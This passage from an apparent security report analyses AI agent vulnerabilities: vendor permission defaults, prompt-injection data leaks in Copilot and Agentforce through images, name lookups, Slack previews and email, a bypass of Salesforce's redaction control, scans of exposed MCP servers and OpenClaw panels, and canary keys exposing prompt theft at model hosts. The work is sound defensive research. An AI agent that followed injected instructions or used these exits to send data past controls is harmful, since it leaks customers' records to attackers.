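Anthropic closed the report about the side panel's address for a different reason. It argued that only the extension sets that option, and only for tasks the user has already told it to run unattended. Google's "working as intended" response relies on similar reasoning. On this view, the vendor supplies a product that does what its settings allow, and the customer is responsible for the settings.

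There are good reasons for this view. Google can't know which buckets the shop's agent needs, but the shop can find out. A default account with almost no permissions would make many agents fail on their first day, and a hurried team might then grant far more permissions than Google would have. Several of the attacks also start with someone who already has the customer's permission to edit an agent or run commands on its machine. Customers often had a safer option too, such as supplying their own account on Vertex AI, leaving the role off a code sandbox in AgentCore, or requiring a second login factor in ServiceNow.

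One argument against holding customers responsible is that earlier customers can hardly have accepted the risk knowingly, because Google explained how Vertex AI uses its accounts only after Unit 42 had reported the problem. Shparaga and Hasson call these accounts "invisible" because Google creates and manages them. An excessive permission also causes no errors that would lead a customer to look for it, which was Saltzer and Schroeder's reason for denying access by default. And a vendor can correct a default once for everybody, whereas thousands of customers would each have to find and correct it.

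It also matters whether the customer had any way to change the default.

| Default | Could customers change it? | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Vertex AI's account can read every bucket in the project | Yes, by supplying their own account | Google revised its documentation |
| Vertex AI's tokens are broad enough to cover Gmail and Drive | No | Google still requires a separate permission for access |
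| ServiceNow accepts an email address as proof of identity | Yes, by requiring a second login factor | ServiceNow replaced the shared secret and removed the example agent |
| Dialogflow CX runs all agents' code in one environment | No | Google repaired the flaw |
| AgentCore's full-access policy includes the right to run commands | Yes, by denying that permission | AWS advises customers to withhold it |

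Google and Amazon mostly repaired what customers could not change and documented the rest. This division of labour is defensible if customers read the documentation, but an agent deployed last year will keep using the old account until somebody updates it. ServiceNow did more. Although its customers could have required a second login factor, it warned them about the flaw, replaced the shared secret and removed the dangerous agent.

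The stronger argument is that the vendor is responsible for what a default permits, and that the customer becomes responsible for keeping it once the vendor explains the consequences and offers a workable alternative. By that standard, Google's position on the Vertex AI account improved when it revised the documentation. Its earlier reply about Ray remains weak, because the name "Viewer" implied the opposite of what the role allowed. Amazon's position is in between, since its advice is clear but its own full-access policy includes the permission it tells customers to withhold.

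No setting in Claude for Chrome makes Claude check where a click came from, so the problem of simulated clicks isn't one of defaults. Only Anthropic can add that check. A user who turns on "Act without asking" can fairly be held to the choice to let Claude carry out the user's tasks unattended, but that choice doesn't include letting other extensions choose the tasks. Anthropic's argument about the side panel is stronger, because in July outsiders had no direct way to set the option. The argument would fail if a later flaw gave them one, which is why Manifold wants the panel to start in the asking mode every time.

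## Tests of how data can leave commercial platforms

An agent's designers can list its actions, such as sending an email or paying a refund, more easily than they can list what other programs will do with the text it writes. A browser loads the images in a reply, and a chat service fetches a preview of a link, without any further action by the agent. Security companies have found data leaving this way from Microsoft and Salesforce products, and more than once from the same product.

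### Why an agent has more exits than its designers list

Suppose the kitchenware shop's agent has Mara's address in its prompt and follows an instruction that an attacker planted in a message. The simplest way to leak the address is through a link in the reply. A link can contain data after the site's name, and whoever runs the site receives that data when someone clicks.

An image can leak data without a click because the browser requests it as soon as the reply appears on screen. The request contains the image's full address, including any data the agent put there. Zenity, the company that runs Zenity Labs, dates this technique to June 2023, when Johann Rehberger demonstrated it on a Bing assistant. Link previews work similarly, except that the chat service's servers make the request.

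Before making any of these requests, a computer has to look up the numeric address for the site's name. The lookup normally reaches a server that the domain's owner has chosen, so an attacker who owns a domain can see which names are looked up under it. If the agent has put data in the name, the lookup alone can deliver that data to the attacker, even when a firewall then blocks the connection.

Agents that write code can also download packages. Installing a package can run code that opens its own connections, unless the sandbox restricts them. Data can also leave through tools that send messages. An email, a channel post or the free-text field of a refund call can contain more than the task needs.

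An ordinary review checks the agent's tools, its permissions and the destinations the company's firewall allows. Judging by how those controls work, they cover some of the routes by which data can leave much better than others.

| Exit | What makes the request | What an ordinary review covers |
|---|---|---|
| Link | The reader's browser, after a click | Most of it, if a filter removes unapproved links |
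| Image | The reader's browser, at once | The list of approved sites, but seldom who owns each site now |
| Link preview | The chat service's servers | Little, because the request does not cross the company's network |
| Name lookup | The computer that opens the address | Little, because rules for web traffic often let lookups through |
| Package download | The sandbox where the agent runs code | The source of the packages, but not what each one does during installation |
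| Message from a tool | The tool's own service | Whether the agent may send messages, but not what each one contains |

Vendors' documents do not fill these gaps. Salesforce's *Vulnerability/Penetration Report Summary* (2025) for Agentforce, its agent platform, describes the tests and their scope but omits the findings, so a buyer cannot learn from it whether any data got out. A control can also be weaker than its name suggests. Glean, a workplace assistant, lets customers set its link check to remove untrusted addresses or only to log them, in which case the reply reaches the reader unchanged.

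### EchoLeak and later findings in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a person's email, documents and chats, and it can read whatever that person can read. In June 2025, the security research group Aim Labs published EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a vulnerability through which an email from a stranger could make Copilot send some of this material out of the company without the victim clicking on anything.

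EchoLeak is a clear example of a one-sided check. Copilot's reads were legitimate because the user had a right to see the material, but there was no effective check on where the contents of the answer would go. Rehberger had shown two years earlier that data could leave another Microsoft assistant through images, so a reviewer could have known to test for this.

Whatever Microsoft changed after EchoLeak did not close every route by which an email could cause data to leak. On December 3, 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), a report for the network security company Cato Networks, announced three more zero-click chains in the same product. Some of them may depend on features that Microsoft added later, so the original repair was not necessarily poor, but repairing one route does not show customers that the others are closed.

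### Early findings in Salesforce Agentforce

The findings in Agentforce are easier to compare because they all start with Web-to-Lead, a Salesforce form that many companies put on their public websites. Anyone can fill it in without an account, and the text goes straight into the customer database as a sales enquiry, or *lead*. When an employee later asks an agent to handle the lead, the agent reads the stranger's text while it has access to other customers' records.

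Noma Security found the first of these flaws, ForcedLeak, in July 2025. According to The Hacker News (2025), it had a severity of 9.4 out of 10 and affected any organisation that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead turned on. The agent could put customers' email addresses into an image URL. Salesforce let its pages load images only from approved domains, but the registration of one of those domains had expired, as Willison explains in *ForcedLeak*. Anyone could buy that domain and receive the data. Monitoring would probably not have helped, because data sent to an approved domain triggers no outbound alert, according to Varonis' *ForcedLeak and the Future of AI Agent Security* (2025).

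Salesforce corrected the list and added a second control, Trusted URLs, which removes every web address from the agent's output except those on sites that administrators have approved. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* describes the change as mandatory, so customers had to add every outside domain their agents needed or risk disruption.

The new control covers links, images and page markup that Agentforce displays in Salesforce's web application, as the security company PromptArmor explains in *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk*. It does not cover what an agent does with its tools, so data can still leave that way unless other defences, such as human approval, prevent it.

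In April 2026, Capsule Security published PipeLeak, an attack that also began with a public lead form but had the agent send the data by email. It didn't need to display a link, so the redaction control had nothing to remove. According to a news article on longform.social, one submission could extract many leads. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) reported that Salesforce had patched the flaw.

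### SalesBleed

Zenity Labs reported the SalesBleed attack to Salesforce on June 1, 2026 and published it on September 24. The attack also began with text in a Web-to-Lead form. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) lists three conditions that made it possible: the agent read text from outsiders, could display links or images, and had access to sensitive records. These conditions closely match Willison's lethal trifecta. The researchers extracted company names and deal sizes, but the agent could have sent any record it could query.

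The redaction control failed because it did not recognise every address that could reach the network. Antipov (2026), in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*, reports that the control misread some kinds of address and left them in the reply as images, which the employee's browser then requested. Poireault reports that the data left through a name lookup. The two descriptions are compatible, since a browser has to look up a site's name before requesting an image from it.

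Agentforce sometimes showed the employee a message that a security policy had blocked the content, even though the request had already gone out with the data. An auditor who watched only the screen could have concluded that the control worked. Antipov compares this with a flaw in the coding tool Kiro, where data could leave before the user pressed the button to give permission. In both products, a test would have had to record outgoing traffic to catch the leak.

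SalesBleed also used Slack in two ways. Slack's automatic preview requested the attacker's address as soon as a link appeared in a message, which gave the data another way out. Agentforce's ready-made action for replying in a Slack thread did not require approval or make clear who had started the message, so a stranger could make the agent post phishing messages to a company's staff. This is a permission leak because the stranger gains the agent's right to post inside the company.

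The missing approval is surprising because a year earlier, in August 2025, Salesforce's *Security Advisories* had announced that the company was requiring human confirmation for all Agentforce standard actions. The Slack action may have been added later, or it may not count as a standard action. Either way, the announcement could not replace a current list of actions that run without approval.

Poireault reports that Salesforce fixed the redaction bypass on August 18, and Antipov says the fix was confirmed the next day. Poireault treats that fix as the end of the problem, while Antipov reports that the Slack messages did not show their origin correctly until about August 20 and that the whole repair, including mandatory approval, was confirmed by September 21. Both accounts rely on Zenity Labs' research, so they do not independently confirm the flaw.

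A customer who followed only official notices could have missed most of this history. Salesforce's published advisories up to October 2, 2025 include no entry for ForcedLeak. The company had issued no public advisory for PipeLeak when Capsule's findings appeared, according to an article on diyhaven858.wasmer.app. SalesBleed has no CVE number, the usual public identifier for a software flaw, according to the Japanese report *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (三村, 2026).

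### Whether the injection or the exit is the flaw

One could object that these are all prompt injection flaws, and that calling them audit gaps misplaces the fault. Images and emails are ordinary features that did no harm here until a model followed an attacker's instructions. A model that ignored instructions in customer records would have resisted these attacks even if every route for sending data out had been open. Official classifications give the objection some support. Capsule published PipeLeak together with ShareLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) describes the result of ShareLeak as exposure of sensitive information, but classifies the underlying weakness as command injection.

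These attacks needed both an injection to start the flow of data and an unchecked exit to let the data out, so removing either one would have stopped the leak. The vendors' later changes give some indication of which was easier to remove.

Salesforce's changes mainly limited how data could leave through its agents. After ForcedLeak, it corrected the list of image sites and restricted the addresses an agent could display. After SalesBleed, it repaired that restriction and required approval for Slack messages. None of these changes stops an agent from following instructions in a lead, a point 三村 makes about Trusted URLs in particular. Yet Zenity Labs reports that the published attack no longer works. Salesforce also offers a detector for injected text, but PromptArmor describes it as a beta feature, so it is unlikely to be the reason the attack stopped working.

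There is less evidence from Microsoft. It fixed ShareLeak on its own side, with nothing for customers to install, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the fix addressed the injection or the route by which data left. According to the article on longform.social, Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the behaviour during the attack, but the data still left by email.

However, in the year after ForcedLeak, researchers twice found another unblocked exit for data in Agentforce. People who would rather fix prompt injection can fairly argue that exits are as hard to list as malicious sentences, which is a good reason not to rely on closing exits one at a time. The argument is weaker against a design that blocks all outgoing traffic except what the task requires, because that design doesn't need a complete list of exits.

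Closing an exit also doesn't remove the injected text. In SalesBleed, the malicious lead stayed in the database, and each new request about it could trigger the instruction again. A lead planted before the repair could become dangerous again if a new feature opened another exit. Even with no exit, the injected text could still cause the agent to mislead the employee who reads its answer.

The term "audit gap" fits some of these flaws better than others. The expired domain is the clearest case, since anyone who had checked who owned the approved sites would have found it. Anyone who listed the agent's tools would also have seen that email could carry data out. But the redaction flaw was a bug in a defence Salesforce had built for this purpose, and a reviewer reading its settings would have seen nothing wrong. Only hostile testing was likely to find it. It counts as an audit gap because an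 audit has to test that a rule holds, and nobody had tested this one on every kind of address.

Exit controls can block legitimate content, which may lead administrators to loosen them over time. On Trailhead, Salesforce's community site, a customer complained that redaction was hiding links to the company's own help articles even after the customer had marked the domains as trusted. An administrator might be tempted to respond by approving a broad range of sites, but PromptArmor warns against patterns that admit any site hosting content from outsiders. Mandatory approval in Slack is probably a weaker barrier than a fixed rule about destinations, because most testers in Anthropic's study of approval requests let a dangerous command through.

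### What a demonstration proves

A demonstration proves that a path existed in one version and configuration of a product, but not that anyone else used it. Reports often confuse the two. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an AI incident database entry with a machine-written summary, counts Capsule's findings as vulnerabilities exploited in practice. But the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists exploitation of ShareLeak as "none". Varonis called ForcedLeak "actively exploitable", which could be misread to mean that attackers were already exploiting it. 三村 found no sign of real-world abuse of SalesBleed in the public material.

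The absence of known attacks is also weak evidence. A request to an approved domain raises no alert, and a preview request comes from Slack's servers, so the victim's network log can't record it. The employee may see only a normal summary or a notice that the platform has blocked something.

How much data an attacker could have taken also depends on the set-up. In Zenity Labs' test, the agent could read customer accounts as well as leads, so a company that had limited its agent to leads would have exposed less data. PipeLeak needed an agent that could send email. The kitchenware shop can therefore learn more about its exposure from checking whether strangers can write to its customer records, what its agent can read and where the agent can send data than from ForcedLeak's severity score of 9.4.

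## Large-scale scans of agent code and public tool servers

The tests of commercial platforms each examined one hand-picked product. A scan applies the same test to thousands of programs, so it can produce a rate, although the rate means little without its denominator. Most scans of agent software cover the tool boundary, because many tool servers answer requests over the internet and many more have published source code.

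### Finding and testing live servers

In July 2026, *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) searched eleven sources for MCP servers: a public log of website certificates, the code hosts GitHub and Hugging Face, the package registries npm and PyPI, three directories of MCP servers, and the internet-wide search engines Censys, FOFA and Shodan. It counted a candidate address as a server if the address completed the opening handshake, in which the two sides state their protocol versions and capabilities.

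Four runs between July 15 and July 24 confirmed 640 different servers, and 414 of them went through the full set of tests. Some tests only read a server's descriptions of its tools, while others called the tools with test values and compared the replies. The software scored each result from 0 to 100 for confidence, and Padilla manually reviewed those scoring at least 70. This led to 68 vulnerability reports, 19 of which were public when the paper appeared.

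The paper's best-known figures have different denominators.

| Figure | Count | Denominator | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No OAuth | 380 (91.8%) | 414 fully tested servers | Absence of one login standard |
| No credential needed | 106 (22.8%) | 464 servers confirmed on July 21 | Tools that anyone can call |
| Shell execution | 687 tools | All tools on 640 confirmed servers | Tools whose names and descriptions suggest that they run system commands |
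| Gone in about 72 hours | 193 (41.6%) | 464 servers confirmed on July 21 | No valid handshake on July 24 |

A tool that runs any command for any caller gives strangers control of the machine, or at least of the sandbox around it. But 687 is a count of tools, so a server with ten such tools counts ten times. Padilla describes all 687 as lacking access control, which is hard to reconcile with the much smaller share of servers that needed no credential. The tests also sent only harmless commands, so they could not show how much damage each tool would allow.

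The disappearance rate may partly reflect how the scan worked. The four runs confirmed 72, 140, 464 and 296 servers, and the count more than tripled between the second and third runs while the list of candidate addresses grew by only 13%. A server could also fail to complete a handshake because a developer had closed the laptop it ran on. Servers with a critical rating disappeared less often (9 of 41) than the rest, so the short life of many experimental servers offers little reassurance.

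Even a confirmed finding can rest on indirect evidence. One server had a tool that fetched any web address it received, including the internal address from which a machine in Amazon's cloud can obtain credentials. Padilla concluded that the credentials were reachable because the reply took 11.9 seconds instead of 0.3. The delay suggests that the server tried to connect, but a failed connection can also be slow. Either way, the tool didn't check which addresses it was given, and the developer added a list of approved sites.

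### What a server without OAuth may still check

A server without OAuth may still require a fixed token or an API key, though Padilla's discussion calls the 91.8% "unauthenticated". The tests also raised the figure by excluding any server that required a credential before completing the handshake.

A larger survey, *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), separates the two cases. It started with 28,715 candidate addresses from FOFA and Shodan and confirmed 7,973 live servers. Two researchers checked 100 of these by hand and found that only one was not an MCP server.

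| Credential required | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |

About 70% of these servers had no OAuth, compared with 91.8% of the servers that Padilla tested. Of those without OAuth, roughly four in ten required some other credential. A fixed key can be enough for the kitchenware shop's refund server if the shop's agent is its only caller. But the key, like the service account's log-in, identifies the agent and not Mara. Some of the keys in Padilla's reports were also empty or easy to guess.

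Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations. But one was a customer database that a company had meant to keep internal. Anyone who could connect to it could query more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and home or business addresses. This single case does not show how common such exposures are.

Neither study's method could reach servers on private networks or on users' own computers, which Padilla thinks may be the majority. Even on the public internet, a Censys search in May 2026 returned about 21,000 MCP endpoints, over thirty times the number Padilla confirmed. The rates therefore describe only the servers each method could find, which would exclude the shop's refund server if it sits behind a firewall.

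### Flaws in servers that do use OAuth

OAuth can also fail. After a user approves access, the login service sends a one-time code to a return address, and the agent's software exchanges the code for an access token. An attacker who can change the return address may receive the code.

Many MCP servers let new software register itself, since their operators cannot know in advance which agents will connect. Zhou and colleagues found this feature, called dynamic client registration, on 1,118 of the 2,428 OAuth servers. They then removed duplicates, broken servers, and 316 servers that had strict company access controls. Each of the remaining 119 had at least one confirmed flaw.

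| Class, with share of the 119 servers affected | Flaw | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic registration (96.6%) | Accepts any return address from unknown software | 114 |
| | Accepts an identifier that nobody registered | 12 |
| Software on the user's side (85.7%) | Lets software skip or weaken the protection against stolen codes | 81 |
| | Approval page does not show where the code will go | 72 |
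| Login passed on to another service (15.1%) | Omits the protection against stolen codes in the second login | 12 |
| | Trusts routing data that an attacker could alter | 7 |
| General OAuth mistakes (28.6%) | Accepts a return address that differs from the registered one | 28 |
| | Accepts the same code twice | 6 |
| | Does not reliably tie the login to the user's session | 3 |

The rows add up to 335 flaws, although the paper gives a total of 325.

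The way the researchers chose the servers makes it less surprising that every one failed. The 119 servers are about 5% of the OAuth servers, and all of them allow automatic registration, where the most common flaw occurs. The researchers also removed servers with strict company controls, which probably made the sample less secure. An attacker who uses the registration flaw still has to persuade a user to open a deceptive link and approve the request.

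Developers also had some reason to think they were following the rules, because MCP's specification recommended automatic registration in March 2025 and did not demote it to a fallback until that November. Still, seven of the nine CVE numbers that Zhou and colleagues obtained concern this flaw. An audit that checked only whether a server uses OAuth would have passed all 119 servers.

### How a scanner follows data to a tool call

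Tests from outside can miss faults that are visible in the source code. Scanners usually look for these faults with *taint analysis*, which follows data from a *source*, where an outsider may control it, to a *sink*, where it could do harm. Suppose the shop has a tool that prints a receipt by putting an order number into a system command. The model supplies the order number, perhaps from a stranger's message, so the tool's input is a source. The function that runs the command is the sink. A scanner reports a fault if the order number can reach that function without a suitable check.

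Existing tools for web software look mainly for data arriving in web requests. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* argues that agents also get data from other sources, including retrieved documents, tool results and the arguments the model writes.

Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Audit*, built such a scanner for agents written in Python. It marks the sources, maps how values pass between variables, looks for checks along the way, and searches for a path to a dangerous function. A finding starts with a confidence of 0.90 if it lies in a function that an agent can call as a tool, and 0.55 if it lies elsewhere. A recognised check multiplies the score by 0.20. For the receipt tool, a check would therefore give

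0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18

The scanner hides findings that score below 0.30, so the developer would not see this one unless another rule raised its score. One of the recognised checks only tests a value's type, so a developer who confirmed only that the order number was text could hide a real fault. The scanner also follows data only within a single function, so it could miss the fault if the receipt tool passed the number to a second function that ran the command.

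Some faults are in configuration files rather than in the flow of data through code. An MCP configuration file lists the servers an agent may start, the folders those servers can open and the keys they receive. A line that gives a tool server access to the whole disk can be a fault even though it is valid and nothing in the program misuses it. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the general-purpose scanners Bandit and Semgrep found none of the MCP configuration faults. Agent Audit reads these files as structured settings and has rules for problems such as excessive folder access, unverified servers and missing authentication.

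The paper says that this analysis is fundamentally beyond the other two scanners because they treat configuration files as opaque data. But it also rates Semgrep's support for MCP files as partial, so suitable rules might close some of the gap. Agent Audit found 40 of the 42 known faults in the whole test set and raised six false alarms. Semgrep found 10 and Bandit found 11, both without false alarms. Agent Audit's developers also built the test set, so the tool may score lower on other code.

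### The 617 findings in *Auditable Agents*

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used this scanner to support a broader argument about records. They call a system *auditable* if it keeps and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to determine whether it followed a policy and, if not, who was responsible. The evidence has to establish what happened, in what context, whether the action complied, who caused it, and whether the record is intact. Each condition has measures, such as the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, and the operator sets the minimum values.

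A single missing field can make an audit impossible. Suppose the shop requires a manager's approval for refunds above £100, but its log omits approvals. More entries of the same kind would not help, because none would show whether a manager approved the refund. Nian and colleagues call compliance undecidable in such a case. Their definition makes the idea of an unusable record precise by tying it to a particular question that auditors cannot answer from the record.

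Nian and colleagues did not measure these conditions directly. They scanned six open-source agent projects and got 617 security findings, 269 of which the scanner rated critical. About 64% of the findings involved tools that accept unchecked input from the model. They reason that software with such gaps is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That is plausible for forged or missing entries, but a project could pass unchecked text to a command and still record the whole event accurately.

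A critical rating measures how bad a fault would be if it were real. Only 134 of the 617 findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier, so at least 135 of the critical ones were outside it. Some may also describe intended behaviour, since one of the six projects, CodeAct, is designed to let models act by running code.

In their appendix, Nian and colleagues report that a newer version of the scanner produced 680 findings for OpenClaw. Automatic sorting classified 615 of them as likely false positives, mostly because OpenClaw deliberately trusts its plugins. The researchers list 31 of the other 65 as confirmed and 34 as needing manual review. These proportions may not apply to the six projects, but the 617 findings should be read as leads to investigate. The researchers acknowledge that all their evidence comes from tools they developed.

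### From possible flaws to confirmed ones

A suspicious path in the code is only a possible flaw, since a check elsewhere may block it or the agent may never call the tool that way. Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested such paths in *VIPER-MCP* by running the servers. They collected 47,647 repositories from GitHub and kept 39,884 that contained MCP servers in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. When taint analysis found a suspicious path, their system started the server, let an agent use it, and recorded whether a test value reached the dangerous function. They counted a flaw only if the test had an observable effect.

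The scan confirmed 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities, 67 of which had received CVE numbers when the paper appeared. One was in bytebot, a popular agent that operates a computer. Its tool for saving files put the file path into a command run with administrator rights without first checking the path.

Agents often rewrote suspicious values into harmless ones before they called a tool. One failed attempt is poor evidence that the tool is safe, because a differently worded request may get the value through. The results also depended on which models the scanner used. In a comparison on 130 vulnerable servers, different combinations of models triggered flaws in between 0 and 88 servers.

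The 106 flaws amount to about one for every 376 repositories, but this is a minimum. The scan covered three types of flaw and left out login checks and any tool whose purpose is to run commands, the problems behind Padilla's most striking numbers. It also had to start each server, and some depend on outside services that were unavailable.

Sun and colleagues report that their system missed ten of the 130 vulnerable servers, or 7.7%. However, the system had discovered 67 of those servers itself. The ten misses involved types of flaw that it does not look for, so they presumably came from the other 63, which would make the miss rate among those about 16%.

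Scanners that do not read the code did much worse. Cisco's MCP Scanner judges servers largely by their tool descriptions, which can show that a tool is powerful but not whether its code handles a file path safely. It wrongly flagged 24.6% of 130 non-vulnerable servers and missed 73.1% of the vulnerable ones. MCPSafetyScanner, which probes running servers, wrongly flagged 43.1% and missed 63.8%.

Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, examined whether tools on the same server become dangerous in combination. In their example, one tool runs commands but rejects any that contain forbidden words, and another writes files. The first tool doesn't check the contents of files that a command runs, so the second can write the forbidden words into a file that the first then runs. A reviewer who checked each tool separately could approve both.

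Their scanner produced 27,123 reports from 10,121 servers, of which 8,422 reports involved chains of tools. A language model proposed each flaw and outlined how to demonstrate it. Automatic checks then removed proposals that did not fit the code. The researchers tested 150 reports by hand and confirmed 124, including 19 of the 20 that involved chains.

That 83% success rate may not hold for all the reports, because the checked sample differs from the full set. The 150 checked reports came from 100 servers, or 1.5 per server, compared with 2.7 per server overall. Chains made up 13% of the checked reports but 31% of the total.

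The totals from these studies mostly reflect how much proof each one required.

| Study | What it examined | What counted as a finding | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nian and colleagues | 6 projects | A match with a scanner's rules | 617 |
| Zha and colleagues | 10,121 servers | A model's proposal that passed automatic checks | 27,123 |
| Sun and colleagues | 39,884 repositories | An observed effect on a running server | 106 |
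| Padilla | 414 live servers | A live test result that passed manual review | 68 |

### Exposed OpenClaw control panels

Users can run the OpenClaw assistant from a control panel in a web browser. By default, only the computer running OpenClaw can reach the panel. But Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted 21,639 panels on the public internet on January 31, 2026, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. Censys found them by searching for page titles that contained either of the project's two earlier names.

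Most of these panels required a token, so a stranger could reach the login page but not the agent. But a misconfigured panel could reveal every credential the agent used and months of private messages, according to the penetration tester Jamieson O'Reilly, whose findings Krebs on Security (2026) reported in March. O'Reilly said a cursory search had found hundreds of misconfigured panels.

Later counts often blurred this distinction. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reports more than 40,000 exposed instances in the first 24 hours of scanning. HEAL Security's *15,200 OpenClaw Control Panels with Full System Access Exposed to the Internet* divides SecurityScorecard's results into 42,900 addresses with exposed panels and 15,200 instances that attackers could take over. SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by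 misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) describes tens of thousands as open to takeover, which seems to combine the two groups.

The highest totals are hard to reconcile. Another article on longform.social reports that SecurityScorecard counted 135,000 exposed instances in February and Censys counted 63,070 on March 31. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, repeats a figure of more than 500,000 for late March, about eight times the Censys count. It also reports that more than 15,000 instances were open to takeover, which is close to SecurityScorecard's February figure for such instances, so the paper may combine results from different dates.

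Censys' own counts suggest that exposure roughly tripled between January and the end of March. Part of that increase may come from a change in method, because the later count used other signs besides the page title. The apparent fall from SecurityScorecard's 135,000 to Censys' 63,070 is weaker evidence of a trend, because the two companies scan differently.

Researchers also examined the software much more closely after January. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 470 security advisories between January 31 and April 15. The largest group, 121 advisories, concerned the gateway, which connects OpenClaw's other components and controls which of them are trusted. As with the flaws in Google's platforms, the total may partly reflect how many people were looking for flaws.

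User-reported failures follow a similar pattern. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) attributes 35.3% of the weaknesses in such reports to access control, 18.4% to exposure, and 16.7% to injection of all kinds. Users may notice an open panel more easily than an injected instruction, so these shares may not reflect how often each weakness occurs.

By September 2026, OpenClaw had documented which risks its trust model covers and which it leaves to the operator. Panels exposed to the internet in January may still be open, since documentation does not close them. The Censys count from March 31 is too old to show how many remain open, because the number changed quickly in the first three months of the year.

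## Planted secrets traced through model providers

A scanner can test a tool server because the server answers requests from strangers. But it can't detect whether a company that hosts a language model is copying its customers' prompts, because a host that does can return the same replies as one that doesn't. Researchers have therefore planted fake credentials in prompts and waited for someone to use them. In a study published in November 2026, this method exposed break-ins at three model hosts, none of which had noticed.

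### Who can read a prompt

A prompt often passes through several companies. OpenRouter, a popular router, offers more than 600 models from more than 80 hosts (Rašić, 2026, *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security*). The customer names a model and perhaps a preference, such as the lowest price, and OpenRouter picks a host. Encryption protects the prompt between companies but not inside them, so each company on the route can read the whole prompt and reply.

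Agents put more data at risk here than plain chatbots do. A coding agent may send source files and access keys along with the user's question. The kitchenware shop's agent resends Mara's details on every turn of its loop.

People may not know which companies handle their data. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts*, reports that a breach at the model host Fireworks AI exposed some conversations with Notion AI, a different company's assistant. Checking only Notion's security would have missed the place where the leak happened.

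### How a canary traces a leak

The method depends on giving each secret only one way to leak. A researcher creates a unique secret, such as a working key to an empty account at Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The researcher puts the key in a single prompt, sends it once to one provider, and records the time, the model and the privacy settings. If anyone tries to use the key, AWS logs the attempt, and the researcher can look up which prompt contained it.

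When someone uses a planted key, it identifies the prompt that leaked, but not always the company that leaked it, because a prompt sent through a router reaches at least two companies. If someone uses the keys sent through a router to one host, but nobody uses those sent through the same router to other hosts, the router is unlikely to be the source. Sending keys directly to the suspect host would test this further.

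Different kinds of bait detect different kinds of reader. Researchers at the security company Dragos planted AWS keys, hostnames, links and passwords (Cornelißen, 2026, *Dragos*). A program that opens every link it finds will trigger a planted link even if nobody has stolen anything, but a key triggers only if someone extracts it and tries to sign in with it.

A *canary file* is a variant with the unique link or key inside a document. Operators can use it to find out who opens or copies the files in a particular folder. They can plant either kind in their own systems, and Dragos advises developers to treat any use of one as a security incident.

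### Three hosts that did not know about their intruders

HD Moore, Dragos' chief research officer, and his team ran the November study. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that they planted canaries in two million prompts and found three breached providers, theft of prompts, and providers that ignored zero data retention settings. The prompts went to widely used AI services between July and November. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) dates the earliest break-in to mid-July.

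The largest breach involved a couple of hundred AWS keys. The researchers had sent each key once, to a single host, during a few short periods in late October. The attacker stole every request from those periods and tested some of the keys within hours. They then searched the AWS accounts for more credentials and tried to add new users, which would have let them keep their access.

Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the host had rejected before any model processed them, so the attacker must have been copying traffic before it reached the software that runs the models. The researchers also concluded that the same attacker had probably broken into two of the hosts, because one rented server used keys from both.

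In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests carried a zero data retention flag. The hosts may still have kept their promise not to store these requests, since an intruder can copy data that a host never stores. Moore notes that the flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside.

The hosts handled real customers' requests alongside the test requests, and Dragos believes the attackers almost certainly copied the real ones too (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*). This is an inference, but a strong one for the October breach, because the attacker took every test request and had no apparent way to tell them from real ones.

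The two million prompts show the size of the study, not how often prompts leak. The study found three breached hosts, but there may have been more, because it would have missed any intruder who never used a planted secret. Dividing three by OpenRouter's 80 or so hosts would not give a breach rate, because the study also covered services outside OpenRouter.

### Resellers that logged prompts and a router that forwarded them

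Some prompts leaked without a break-in. On one marketplace for model access, each request goes to the seller with the lowest price. The researchers found sellers who offered very low prices and used request logging to keep what customers sent. These sellers appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One of them, using a Mac in France, took passwords from two prompts and typed them by hand into the researchers' test servers, then tried several AWS keys from the same computer.

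The researchers had sent one of those keys through a different router rather than directly to the marketplace. That router was secretly forwarding part of its traffic to the marketplace, and has since told Dragos that it stopped. A review of the router's contract or security certificates would probably not have revealed the extra company, because the router had disclosed it to no one. This boundary was missing from every customer's inventory, and the researchers found it because the key was unique to one request.

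The team also traced about 2,000 routes that requests could take and found several hundred systems it could not identify. One seller was adding about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt. This creates a different kind of risk, because an agent may act on text that neither the user nor the operator wrote.

### Links that someone opened despite zero data retention

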